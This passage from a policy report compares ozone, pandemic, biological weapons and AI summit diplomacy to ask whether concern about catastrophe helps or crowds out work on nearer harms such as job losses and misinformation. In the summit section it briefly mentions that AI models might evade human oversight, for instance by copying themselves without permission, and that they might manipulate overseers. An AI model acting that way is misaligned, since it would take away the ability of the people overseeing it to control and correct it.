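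Members answered Duraisamy's legal objection by pointing to the Vienna Convention, which obliges them to protect health and the environment from changes in climate that affect the ozone layer. The ozone treaty was also a practical choice because it controls how much of a chemical countries make and use. That approach suits a refrigerant that is made in a few factories and has replacements for many uses.

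The Ozone Secretariat expects the Kigali Amendment to prevent emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Andersen and colleagues estimate a lower range, 0.2 to 0.4°C.

Fear of climate change was part of the reason for the amendment, and presumably the main one for a low-lying island state like Micronesia. Fear of ozone loss was not a reason, since HFCs pose almost no threat to ozone. But the amendment could use the ozone treaty's existing fund, technical panels and officials who already knew the industry. China and India agreed to use the treaty for HFCs because of markets, money and their relations with the United States.

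### Implementation in 2026

By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Ukraine and Kazakhstan were among the 22 that had not. The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all members have met their first targets.

The early targets are loose, though. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, told the Multilateral Fund's committee that, by its calculation, 82 per cent of the national plans so far allow HFC use to grow until at least 2029 (EIA 2026). A country can increase its use without breaking its freeze if its limit is higher than its present use.

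The Multilateral Fund's budget has shrunk. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members gave it $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica. The previous three-year budget was $965 million. The United States had argued that this was far more than developing countries could use, and the large unspent sum gives that argument some support.

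Cheating is harder to deal with. Scientists measure considerably more HFC-23 in the atmosphere than countries' reports can explain. The Kigali meeting asked members to share data on this voluntarily, but the Ozone Secretariat says they could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Members can be firm with a small offender, though. According to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025), they suspended HCFC trade with North Korea in 2025 for repeatedly exceeding its limits, the first time they had imposed such a penalty.

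In the United States, the Trump administration gave industries five more years to phase out some HFCs. Manufacturers and environmental groups challenged the decision, and California sued as well (Chemnick, *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*, 2026). One refrigeration company, however, is suing because it thinks the rollback should have gone further (McKenna, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, 2026). But many firms that have paid for new equipment would lose if rivals could keep selling the old kind, so an agreement that gets companies to invest in a substitute can give them a reason to defend it.

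### Where the cooperation stopped

The ozone treaty's success has not spread to carbon dioxide. Two weeks after the Kigali meeting agreed its budget, the UN climate talks in Turkey ended without agreement on a proposed "pact", as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports. Many of the same governments attended both meetings, and climate change could do far more damage than HFCs alone. But carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel in almost every industry and home. Parker and Young consider it much harder to tackle than CFCs because cutting it requires far-reaching changes in society.

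Nitrous oxide destroys ozone and warms the climate, so it fits the treaty's purpose better than HFCs do. In July 2026 Lesotho called it the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty's controls and proposed asking the expert panels to assess it. Bahrain, backed by Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and others, replied that farming depends on nitrous oxide and that other conventions would be better suited to address it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Lesotho withdrew the proposal, saying that African countries needed to consult further.

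Nitrous oxide may still be added to the treaty, since Saudi Arabia and Kuwait supported much the same argument about HFCs in 2013 and lost. Switzerland, the EU, Britain and South Africa welcomed further discussion. For now, the treaty covers HFCs, which have almost no effect on ozone, but not nitrous oxide, which destroys it. Whether a gas fell within the treaty's original subject mattered less than who would have to change and what it would cost them. Limiting HFCs involved the same chemical companies, officials and fund as limiting CFCs, whereas limits on nitrous oxide would affect millions of farmers.

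### Which AI issues resemble HFCs

Some campaigners cite the ozone treaty as a model for AI. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode with the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon, discusses what it can teach people about "the global crisis of uncontrollable AI". The treaty began with a small group of countries that included the main producers, and the others joined over the following decades, partly for trade and financial reasons, bringing membership to 198 today. The episode's summary wrongly describes all 198 "UN member nations" signing in Montreal two years after the discovery of the ozone hole.

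The real history of the ozone treaty is more useful for AI than the legend, because only a few countries can build the most advanced systems and an agreement could start with them. AI also has few leading developers, just as there were few CFC makers.

The comparison is weaker on substitutes, because dangerous AI abilities are harder to replace than CFCs. A refrigerator with a different gas keeps food just as cold. But a developer can't easily stop a model from finding security flaws for thieves without also making it less useful to a bank that wants to find its own. Compliance would also be harder to check. Scientists can detect HFC-23 in the air whatever a government reports, but a secret training run leaves no trace there. In these respects, limiting the most powerful AI looks more like cutting carbon dioxide than replacing CFCs.

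If governments did set up a body to prevent AI catastrophes, the nearer harms most likely to be added to its treaty, as HFCs were added to the ozone treaty, would be those that the companies already covered could reduce cheaply. For example, the largest developers could label the images and video their models generate, stop their leading models from imitating election candidates, and report influence campaigns. A country with a large market could help by requiring labels first, as the EU helped by acting against HFCs, because exporters elsewhere would then have less to lose from a global rule.

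A treaty on catastrophic risk might also cause nearer harms, as the ozone treaty did. For example, strict limits on large models could push developers towards small ones that fall outside the limits but can still produce convincing fakes. Treaty members would then have a direct reason to extend the rules. This scenario is speculative, but it is closer to what happened with HFCs than the idea that diplomats who learn to trust each other will go on to tackle other problems.

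Misinformation from small models that anyone can download is more like nitrous oxide. It is clearly an AI harm, but too many people would have to comply with an agreement. The same is true of abusive hiring and management software, which thousands of employers use. Only a few companies run the recommendation systems that spread falsehoods on social media, just as a few companies made CFCs, but changing these systems could reduce the advertising income those companies depend on. A concentrated industry is therefore not enough for an agreement if its members have no cheap alternative.

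Job losses are the harm most like carbon dioxide, because almost any employer can replace staff with software. The Multilateral Fund's method would also be hard to copy. Yang cites a deal that paid four Chinese manufacturers $18 million to eliminate 3,300 tonnes of HCFCs, or about $5.50 a kilogram. A fund could pay to retrain clerks, but it would struggle to calculate the "incremental cost" of automation when researchers at the Bank of Korea could not isolate the number of jobs lost to AI.

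Even for the issues that resemble HFCs, the ozone timetable would be too slow. Members took seven years to agree on the Kigali Amendment after the first proposal, longer than ChatGPT has existed, and most developing countries don't have to make their first cuts until 2029. Governments that want a catastrophe treaty to help against deepfakes would do better to include a modest labelling rule at the start than to wait for an amendment.

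## Pandemic and biological weapons diplomacy

Governments could extend the ozone treaty to HFCs partly because the same few companies made both HFCs and the chemicals they replaced. Disease is a harder test of spillover because the nearer problems, ordinary illnesses and unequal access to medicine, need the same nurses, laboratories and diplomats as pandemics and biological attacks. In two of the four cases here, governments responded to their fear of these threats by negotiating with each other. In the other two they mostly spent money, and the nearer problems fared differently.

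### Samples in exchange for vaccines

In December 2021, with COVID-19 still spreading, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a treaty on pandemics. Rich countries had bought up the early vaccines, and poorer countries had waited months for theirs. Poorer countries wanted the treaty to stop this from happening again, as well as to help detect the next virus.

*Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* (Cranston, 2025) gives a rough measure of the priorities of low- and middle-income countries. Cranston watched more than 15 hours of webcasts from the talks between November 2023 and March 2024 and counted how often these countries raised each part of the draft. They raised the exchange of pathogens for medical products 58 times, technology transfer and financing 53 times each, and pandemic prevention and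 surveillance nine times. The gap is large, though the webcasts show only part of the bargaining.

Under the exchange, a country that finds a dangerous pathogen quickly shares samples and the genetic sequence. Companies use them to develop tests, vaccines and treatments, and provide part of what they make to countries in need. In *Pathogen sharing in the digital age*, Jon (2025) calls this the treaty's "grand bargain", meant to correct a pattern in which poorer countries often detected pathogens and richer ones hoarded the vaccines.

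Poorer countries insisted on linking samples to vaccines because samples are one of the few things they have that rich countries need. Indonesia used this leverage in 2007, when it stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories after an Australian company developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on a framework for exchanging influenza samples for vaccines and other benefits. A country that promised to share samples immediately, before securing access to vaccines, would lose its leverage just as an outbreak began.

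The treaty protects against this in Article 12, which puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits "on an equal footing" and requires every part of the system to start at the same time ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of its production. It would donate at least 10 per cent of production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. If those manufacturers made 10 billion doses in a year, WHO would get about 2 billion, at least half of them free.

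### How the link delayed the treaty

Governments missed their first deadline, in May 2024. By the time they reached agreement in April 2025, the United States had announced that it was leaving WHO and had stopped taking part in the negotiations. Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, report that the last dispute was over technology transfer, which some countries wanted to keep strictly voluntary while others wanted ways to compel companies to share manufacturing know-how in a crisis. Negotiators settled this with a footnote defining "as mutually agreed". They had already agreed on an outline of the pathogen exchange and left its details to an annex.

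WHO's assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. But under the resolution (WHO, 2025), countries can't sign the agreement until the assembly also adopts its annex. After that, 60 countries must ratify it before it takes effect.

The annex was due in May 2026 but wasn't ready, and the assembly gave negotiators another year, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). In July they considered two competing models. The African countries' version would keep samples and data under the control of countries or regions, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. The European Union's version differs on where the material would be held, who could receive it and when a company's obligation to share benefits would begin.

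Contracts have become the main test of trust. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every bloc of developing countries that spoke in September asked for standard contracts with manufacturers. The EU opposed these, and its chief negotiator had criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that it was normal to want to know what each side had promised. Buder notes that both models include legally binding contracts. Governments disagree only about whether to write complete contracts into the annex or to set minimum terms and let WHO negotiate with each company.

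Member states were also still arguing in September over what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that the mood was calm and that some delegations saw no reason to rush. The account comes from the Third World Network, which supports developing countries in these talks. Another round ended on 13 November without an annex. Members said they still meant to finish it for the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they do, the first signature will come more than five years after the decision to negotiate.

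The delay harms everyone, including poorer countries, which have been promised vaccines but have no right to them. Greenup and colleagues warn that disputes over the annex should not hold the treaty "hostage" indefinitely. "Hostage" fairly describes the effect, but the issues here are more closely connected than in most linked talks. Developing a vaccine depends on information about the pathogen, and a country that expects nothing in return has less reason to report an outbreak quickly.

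WHO's members moved faster on a separate reform. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments cover less than the treaty, so the comparison isn't exact. But a dispute over vaccine contracts could not stop the amendments, because governments had kept them separate from the treaty.

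Poorer countries' leverage may also be shrinking, because a country that withholds a sample has much less to bargain with if the genetic sequence is already online. Some negotiators argue that companies can get the sequences anyway. Pakistan answered in November that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That distinction is real, but a company in a hurry might settle for the sequence.

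### HIV money and other health services

In January 2000 the UN Security Council debated AIDS as a threat to peace and security, and donors soon began to spend far more on it. *Has HIV funding revived lagging health systems?* (Ndaki, 2013) reports that HIV's share of health aid rose from 5.5 per cent in 1998 to nearly half about a decade later. The size of the rise is uncertain. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* gives two estimates of the share in 2007, 23 and 47 per cent, from different data.

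*‘Show me the money’*, an analysis of American health aid from 1995 to 2019, notes that HIV funding for Uganda and Ethiopia in 2003 and 2004 exceeded their governments' entire annual health budgets. Rwanda received $47 million for HIV, which affected about 3 per cent of its people, but $18 million for malaria, then the leading cause of death. In a report, the Rwandan government called this "a gross misallocation of resources".

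The objections that followed resemble those to extinction framing. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* describes how the critic Roger England denied that HIV was a "global catastrophe" and argued that it received more aid than its share of the disease burden justified. Critics also claimed that HIV programmes were undermining poor countries' health systems. Researchers could test this claim because donors' accounts and clinic records go back years.

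Jeremy Shiffman's early study, *Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?* (2008), compared donor funding from 1992 to 2005 for HIV, population programmes (mostly family planning), health systems and the control of other infectious diseases. Population aid stagnated as HIV funding soared, which suggested displacement. But total aid for health and population quadrupled, so funding for some other causes grew too. Shiffman concluded that displacement was probably happening but that the overall growth had softened it.

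Funding for a cause can grow even as its share of health aid falls. If total health aid rises from 100 to 400 while HIV's share rises from 5 to 45 per cent, the share for all other causes falls from 95 to 55 per cent, but the amount they receive rises from 95 to 220. HIV funding may still have crowded them out, because they might have received 250 without the alarm over HIV. They might also have received only 120, in which case the alarm helped them. Shiffman's trends are consistent with both possibilities.

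In *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?* (2011), Grace Lordan, Kam Ki Tang and Fabrizio Carmignani used regression to test whether countries that received more HIV aid got less for other health problems, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them. They found that HIV aid displaced funding for malaria and for the general health sector, and they called the effect on malaria large and worrying. They found no displacement of tuberculosis funding.

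The tuberculosis result makes sense, since tuberculosis is the leading cause of death among people with HIV, so a programme for one has good reason to treat the other. The malaria result is better evidence of crowding out than Shiffman's trends, but it isn't proof, because a donor might have cut malaria aid to a country for another reason in the same years that HIV aid rose.

Aid budgets also don't show what happened to patients. *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery of different* (Grépin, 2012) examined the services people in sub-Saharan Africa received between 2003 and 2010. HIV aid reduced childhood vaccination in some countries, especially those with the fewest health workers per person. But it increased some maternal services, such as blood tests during pregnancy.

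The same HIV funding produced both effects. HIV programmes test pregnant women to keep them from passing the virus to their babies, and the laboratories and antenatal clinics they improve for this purpose serve other women too. But a nurse who moves to an HIV clinic stops giving measles injections, and donors can't train a replacement in a few months. Grépin recommended that donors address such staff shortages from the start and integrate HIV programmes more fully with existing health systems.

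Another 2012 study, *PEPFAR programs linked to more deliveries in health facilities by African women*, looked at clinics funded by PEPFAR, the American government's main HIV programme. It found that HIV treatment at these clinics was associated with more births in health facilities among women without the virus. The programme's buildings and equipment may have helped other patients, but PEPFAR may also have chosen clinics that were already growing.

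These gains may depend on donors staying interested, because laboratories still have to pay technicians after a grant ends. Grépin's *Efficiency considerations of donor fatigue, universal access to ARTs and health systems* uses aid data from 2000 to 2009 to show that growth in HIV funding slowed to less than programmes needed.

### American biodefence research after 2001

In autumn 2001, weeks after the hijackings of 11 September, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Officials feared a much larger attack. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, spent about $50 million on biodefence in 2001 and more than $1.5 billion a year within a few years.

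In March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists sent an open letter to Elias Zerhouni, the NIH's director, which the journal *Science* published. They argued that the agency was diverting research from common diseases to rare ones that might serve as weapons. They counted grants from its infectious disease institute:

| Subject of grants | 1996–2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
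| Feared agents, such as those causing anthrax and plague | 33 | 497 | about 15 times as many |
| Other microbes that cause disease | 627 | 457 | −27% |
| Microbes used as laboratory models | 490 | 289 | −41% |

Zerhouni and Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute, replied that the figures did not show that money had been diverted. The government had added the money specifically for biodefence, so most of it would not have gone to other microbes if there had been no fear of an attack. They also expected the work to help with ordinary infections, since research on how the body fights one bacterium often applies to another.

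The microbiologists' figures overstate the fall because the later period was shorter by most of a year. Per year, grants for model microbes fell by roughly 30 per cent and those for other disease-causing microbes by 10 to 15 per cent. Some of the shift may also have been in how scientists described their work, because a scientist studying a common bacterium had a strong reason to mention anthrax in a grant application.

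But the official reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because people can leave old subjects for newly funded ones even if administrators don't cut the old budgets. The microbiologists wrote that researchers and institutions were leaving ordinary bacteriology, much as nurses moved to HIV clinics. The claim that the money was additional also became less convincing after 2003, when the NIH's budget stopped growing quickly and Congress had to weigh each programme against the others.

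The government's biodefence spending did help against some other diseases. It paid for high-security laboratories, including one in Montana where scientists later studied Ebola and tested a COVID-19 vaccine on monkeys. But these benefits took more than a decade to arrive, and they mostly helped against other dangerous epidemics, with little benefit for people who had ordinary resistant infections in 2005.

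### The Biological Weapons Convention

The same fear did not save an international agreement on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but gives nobody the power to check compliance. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining. In 1994, after that programme and Iraq's had been exposed, the members set up a group to negotiate a verification protocol.

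In return for verification, developing countries wanted action on Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. Under that article, members promise to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology and to avoid hampering one another's development. Many developing countries felt that richer ones had ignored this promise. They objected in particular to the Australia Group, in which mostly Western governments coordinate controls on exports that could help a weapons maker. The 1994 mandate of the convention's Ad Hoc Group therefore covered both verification and Article X.

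The demands for inspections and for easier trade conflicted. A fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, so the countries most worried about weapons were the least willing to loosen controls on selling such equipment. Countries that wanted the equipment saw little reason to accept inspectors unless trade became easier. By spring 2001 the chair had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages, which proposed an organisation to carry out visits and promote cooperation.

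In July the United States rejected the protocol. American officials said that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and biodefence secrets, and that the protocol could weaken export controls. Only the last objection came from the link with Article X. The Bush administration would probably have rejected a text on verification alone, so the link made agreement harder but was not the main reason the protocol failed.

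The anthrax letters arrived two months later. At the convention's review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group negotiating the protocol, and delegates had to suspend the meeting for a year. Americans had rarely been more frightened of biological weapons. Their government responded by funding research at home and controlling exports, neither of which required a rival's consent. With the protocol's failure, developing countries had lost its provisions on cooperation as well as its inspections.

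Members tried again in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention by the end of 2025. Its agenda again includes international cooperation and verification. Delegates have discussed creating two bodies at the same time, one to coordinate technical assistance and one to review new science, which would give each side something it wanted. Because the group works by consensus, a single government can block both.

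The group was still meeting on 7 December 2026, when UN secretary-general António Guterres told it that biological weapons could bring "a catastrophe from which the world might never recover", and that AI was making them easier to develop. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), he pointed out that the convention still has no permanent body to assess science, no mechanism for cooperation and no means of verification. The American position has changed, however. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

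In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as risks from AI. A longer agenda could bring in countries that worry more about their harvests than about weapons laboratories, but it would also create more room for disagreement in a group that has not yet agreed on anything.

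### Why the results differed

| Case | Spillover to nearer problems | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Agreement | A promised share of vaccines, not yet in force | None clear, but the dispute delays the whole treaty |
| HIV funding | Blood tests in pregnancy, probably births in clinics | Malaria and health-sector aid, and childhood vaccination where staff were scarce |
| American biodefence | Laboratories and methods, years later | Probably some research on ordinary microbes |
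| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost none | None clear, but each demand obstructed the other |

Both clear signs of crowding out come from spending, where one side decided alone. A donor or research agency can earmark money for a feared disease without consulting people affected by other diseases. Rwanda's government could complain about the balance between HIV and malaria, but it couldn't veto American aid. Treaty negotiators do have a veto, and poorer countries used theirs to keep vaccines in the Pandemic Agreement, which delayed it. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that crowding out may be more likely when one side can decide alone.

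Earmarked HIV money helped pregnant women, who used the clinics and laboratories it paid for, but harmed vaccination where the two programmes needed the same few nurses. Earmarking therefore tends to help other programmes that share the buildings and equipment it funds, and to harm those that need the same scarce staff. Biodefence grants also had both effects, but the benefits came later because findings about anthrax need years of further research before they help anyone with an ordinary infection.

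Poorer countries had more bargaining power in the pandemic talks than under the Biological Weapons Convention. In the pandemic talks, they had samples that rich countries wanted, and they obtained a specific percentage of production. Under the Convention, they could offer mainly their agreement to inspections, which the United States decided it could do without. Linking issues gains the weaker side little if the stronger side would rather abandon the whole agreement than make the concessions it requires.

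### Where the comparison with AI fails

HIV and COVID-19 were already killing millions of people when governments acted, so each was a nearer harm as well as a feared catastrophe, whereas extinction from AI is only feared. Biodefence is the closest parallel, because the spending was meant to prevent something far worse than the anthrax letters, which killed few people. The evidence of crowding out is also most disputed for biodefence.

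Poorer countries have nothing in AI that gives them the leverage virus samples do. New pathogens can appear anywhere, and the country that finds one controls the first specimens. The most dangerous AI systems are likely to appear in the data centres of a few rich companies, mostly in the United States and China. Other countries have markets, minerals and data, but a developer can often find these elsewhere. Poorer countries therefore probably could not insist on help for displaced workers as firmly as they have insisted on vaccines.

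No government gains from a pandemic, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention have at least formally given up biological weapons. The governments in the AI race, however, want the technology they would have to restrain. An agreement on catastrophic AI risk is therefore harder to reach than one on pandemics, even if the negotiations cover no other issue.

The lesson about clinics applies only partly to AI. A laboratory that tests models for both weapons risks and deepfakes can use the same computers for both. But qualified testers are scarce, as nurses were, and an order to put catastrophic risk first could take all the staff from the deepfake team even while the laboratory's budget grew. Workers who lose their jobs to software have no equivalent of the shared clinic.

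## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

AI's own diplomatic record is short, and it began with a focus on catastrophic risk. In November 2023 Britain held a summit on the most advanced AI systems at Bletchley Park. In a speech a week earlier, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three summits.

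If fear of catastrophe spilled over into cooperation on nearer harms, the later summit agreements should do more about jobs and misinformation than governments were already doing elsewhere. They should also keep what the first agreement achieved on catastrophe, because replacing one subject with another wouldn't count as spillover.

### What governments signed

Each summit ended with at least one declaration, none of them legally binding:

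| Summit | Countries, besides the EU | US and China | Catastrophic risk | Work | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Both | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control | One mention, as an area where people use AI | A risk that advanced AI may amplify |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 | US only | Weapons, and models that evade human oversight | Retraining | None |
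| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | China only | Praise for earlier work on safety | One of five themes | A promise to keep addressing it |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | Both | None | Voluntary principles on reskilling | None |

The governments at Bletchley warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not use the word "extinction". The summit is therefore better evidence about the effects of opening with catastrophic risk than about framing AI specifically as an extinction risk.

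In Seoul, ministers were more specific. Their statement, included in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes two severe risks. A model might help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but governments adopted no thresholds there.

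The subject had disappeared by the New Delhi summit. The declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". It comes closest in saying that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important.

The Bletchley summit was the most concerned with catastrophe, and it also gave misinformation the fullest treatment. Governments there noted that AI can generate deceptive content, and they listed disinformation with cybersecurity and biotechnology among their greatest concerns about advanced systems. The Seoul texts mention manipulation only as something a model might do to its overseers or an attacker might do to a model. Leaders in Seoul did welcome the newly revised AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles cover misinformation, so the leaders may have thought another body was handling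 it. The Paris signatories gave misinformation one sentence, and those in New Delhi ignored it.

Attention to catastrophic risk and to misinformation seems to have declined together, as one might expect if officials see both as safety problems. If one had been crowding out the other, misinformation should have received more attention as catastrophe received less. With only four summits, though, the pattern could be a coincidence.

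The later summits did pay more attention to work. Paris made it one of five themes, alongside public-interest AI, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025). Signatories backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and France released a *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work*. In New Delhi, governments took note of voluntary principles for reskilling and a "playbook" on workforce development. However, they treated workers mainly as people who need new skills. No summit declaration limits how employers may use AI to dismiss staff.

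In 2019, before the first summit, the G20, which includes the United States and China, had also made a stronger commitment to displaced workers than any of the four summit declarations contains. It endorsed AI principles under which governments should ensure a fair transition for workers, including training and support for those who lose their jobs. In 2020 France and Canada led the founding of the Global Partnership on AI, which had a working group on the future of work from the start. France was therefore interested in the future of work before Bletchley, and that interest explains the topic's place on the Paris agenda at least as well as spillover does.

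China never joined the Global Partnership, which worked on jobs and responsible AI, but it did come to Bletchley. Those who hope for spillover can argue that a shared danger may have drawn China to the summit. However, China had endorsed the G20 principles without any talk of extinction, so it was evidently willing to sign a non-binding text about workers.

### What followed the declarations

Companies made the firmest promises, and these concerned catastrophic risk. In Seoul, 16 developers, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of the practice into law, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. California's SB 53 is one example. Some voluntary promises are therefore becoming legal duties,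 but these duties still concern catastrophic risk.

The Paris summit produced new bodies and funding. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports an observatory on AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency, and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI. Governments, companies and foundations also started Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million. It funds things such as open data and tools, which could benefit many people without protecting workers whose employers replace them with AI.

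The declaration that governments issued in New Delhi is about two pages long and contains the word "voluntary" ten times. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. The $200 billion in the headline of *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) was investment, not money for dealing with harms.

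AI companies made one promise there about work, which was to help produce evidence of AI's effects on jobs and skills, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Economists have struggled to separate AI's share of job losses from other causes, so data on how people use the leading models at work could be valuable, though the companies would still choose what to release.

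### The report that Bletchley commissioned

The *International AI Safety Report* is the best-documented case of a project that began with catastrophic risk and later covered nearer harms. After Bletchley, a minister told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

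The 2026 edition has about 50 pages on risks, including eight on loss of control, seven on influence and manipulation, and five on the labour market. The experts estimate that AI could do or assist with some of the tasks in around 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones. They cite a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2 per cent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 per cent. The experts conclude that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that it isn't yet widely used to manipulate people in the real world.

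So governments that met because of catastrophic risk now receive regular scientific advice on both of the nearer harms. China and more than 30 other countries and organisations help choose the advisers. Cooperation on catastrophic risk has carried over to nearer harms in a way that treaties rarely provide, because the same experts apply the same standards of evidence to an escaped model and a shrinking market for translators.

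But the report's 2026 edition no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage, nearer harms that the 2025 edition included. Bengio explains that the experts narrowed their scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, where uncertainty is greatest, and left broader concerns to others such as the UN's scientific panel. They kept job losses and manipulation because more capable models could make them much worse. The narrower scope excludes a biased hiring program that has worked the same way for ten years, although its victims may need help just as much.

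Ministers broadened the summits' agenda but dropped risk from it, while the experts kept risk in their scientific report even as they narrowed its scope. The experts' findings had little visible influence on what ministers agreed. The 2026 edition notes that studies of retraining have had mixed results and mentions slower deployment as one way to give workers time to adapt. Governments meeting in New Delhi the month it was published endorsed reskilling and wide-scale adoption.

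American support for the report has weakened too. The United States backed the first edition, but it is missing from the list of governments that nominated advisers for the second.

### Whether the wider agenda was a reaction

The agenda may have widened because many people disliked its original focus. Two days before Bletchley opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak, which the Trades Union Congress helped organise. They objected that the summit was a closed event about remote existential risks, and that it gave big technology companies a prominent place but largely excluded the workers and communities AI was already affecting. Their examples included people sacked by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan.

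On the summit's first day, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, made a similar argument in London. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, is that not existential for him? So the pressure to discuss nearer harms came largely from critics of the summit's focus. They didn't need to fear catastrophe to care about workers, but the summit let them raise their concerns in front of the world's press.

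Some of what they wanted reached the Bletchley Declaration. Its third paragraph calls for action on fairness, bias, privacy and human rights, and describes all these issues as "critically important". However, the work programme at the end is about frontier AI, in line with the summit's purpose. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives that purpose as finding next steps for developing frontier AI safely.

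Britain and South Korea then added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda for the Seoul summit, as the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* explains. The agenda therefore began to widen under Joe Biden, before the change of government in Washington.

In Paris, a different group of critics had more power. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he noted had been the title of the conference two years earlier. He warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. An opinion piece in The Straits Times mainly blames American pressure for pushing risk and safety into side discussions, although President Emmanuel Macron also wanted to promote French AI companies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that the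 summit had turned to "commercial opportunities".

The unions and Vance both rejected the Bletchley agenda, but the unions wanted rules to protect people from harms already under way, while Vance wanted fewer rules of any kind. The New Delhi declaration, with its emphasis on access, adoption and growth, is much closer to what Vance wanted. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), published in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, welcomed the change as a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

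Governments dropped catastrophic risk from the agenda and focused on economic opportunity instead of nearer harms, which neither side of the dispute over extinction framing can easily explain. If concern about extinction spilled over to nearer harms, governments should have kept catastrophe on the agenda and added protections for workers. Nearer harms should have received more attention once catastrophe was gone if extinction framing had been crowding them out.

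The extinction framing may have caused this by making "safety" sound extreme, which let politicians who wanted growth dismiss every other risk along with extinction. If so, it hurt cooperation on nearer harms by provoking a backlash rather than by competing for attention. Vance's remark about the conference title fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence on its own, because an administration opposed to regulating AI would probably have resisted a summit on workers' rights just as firmly.

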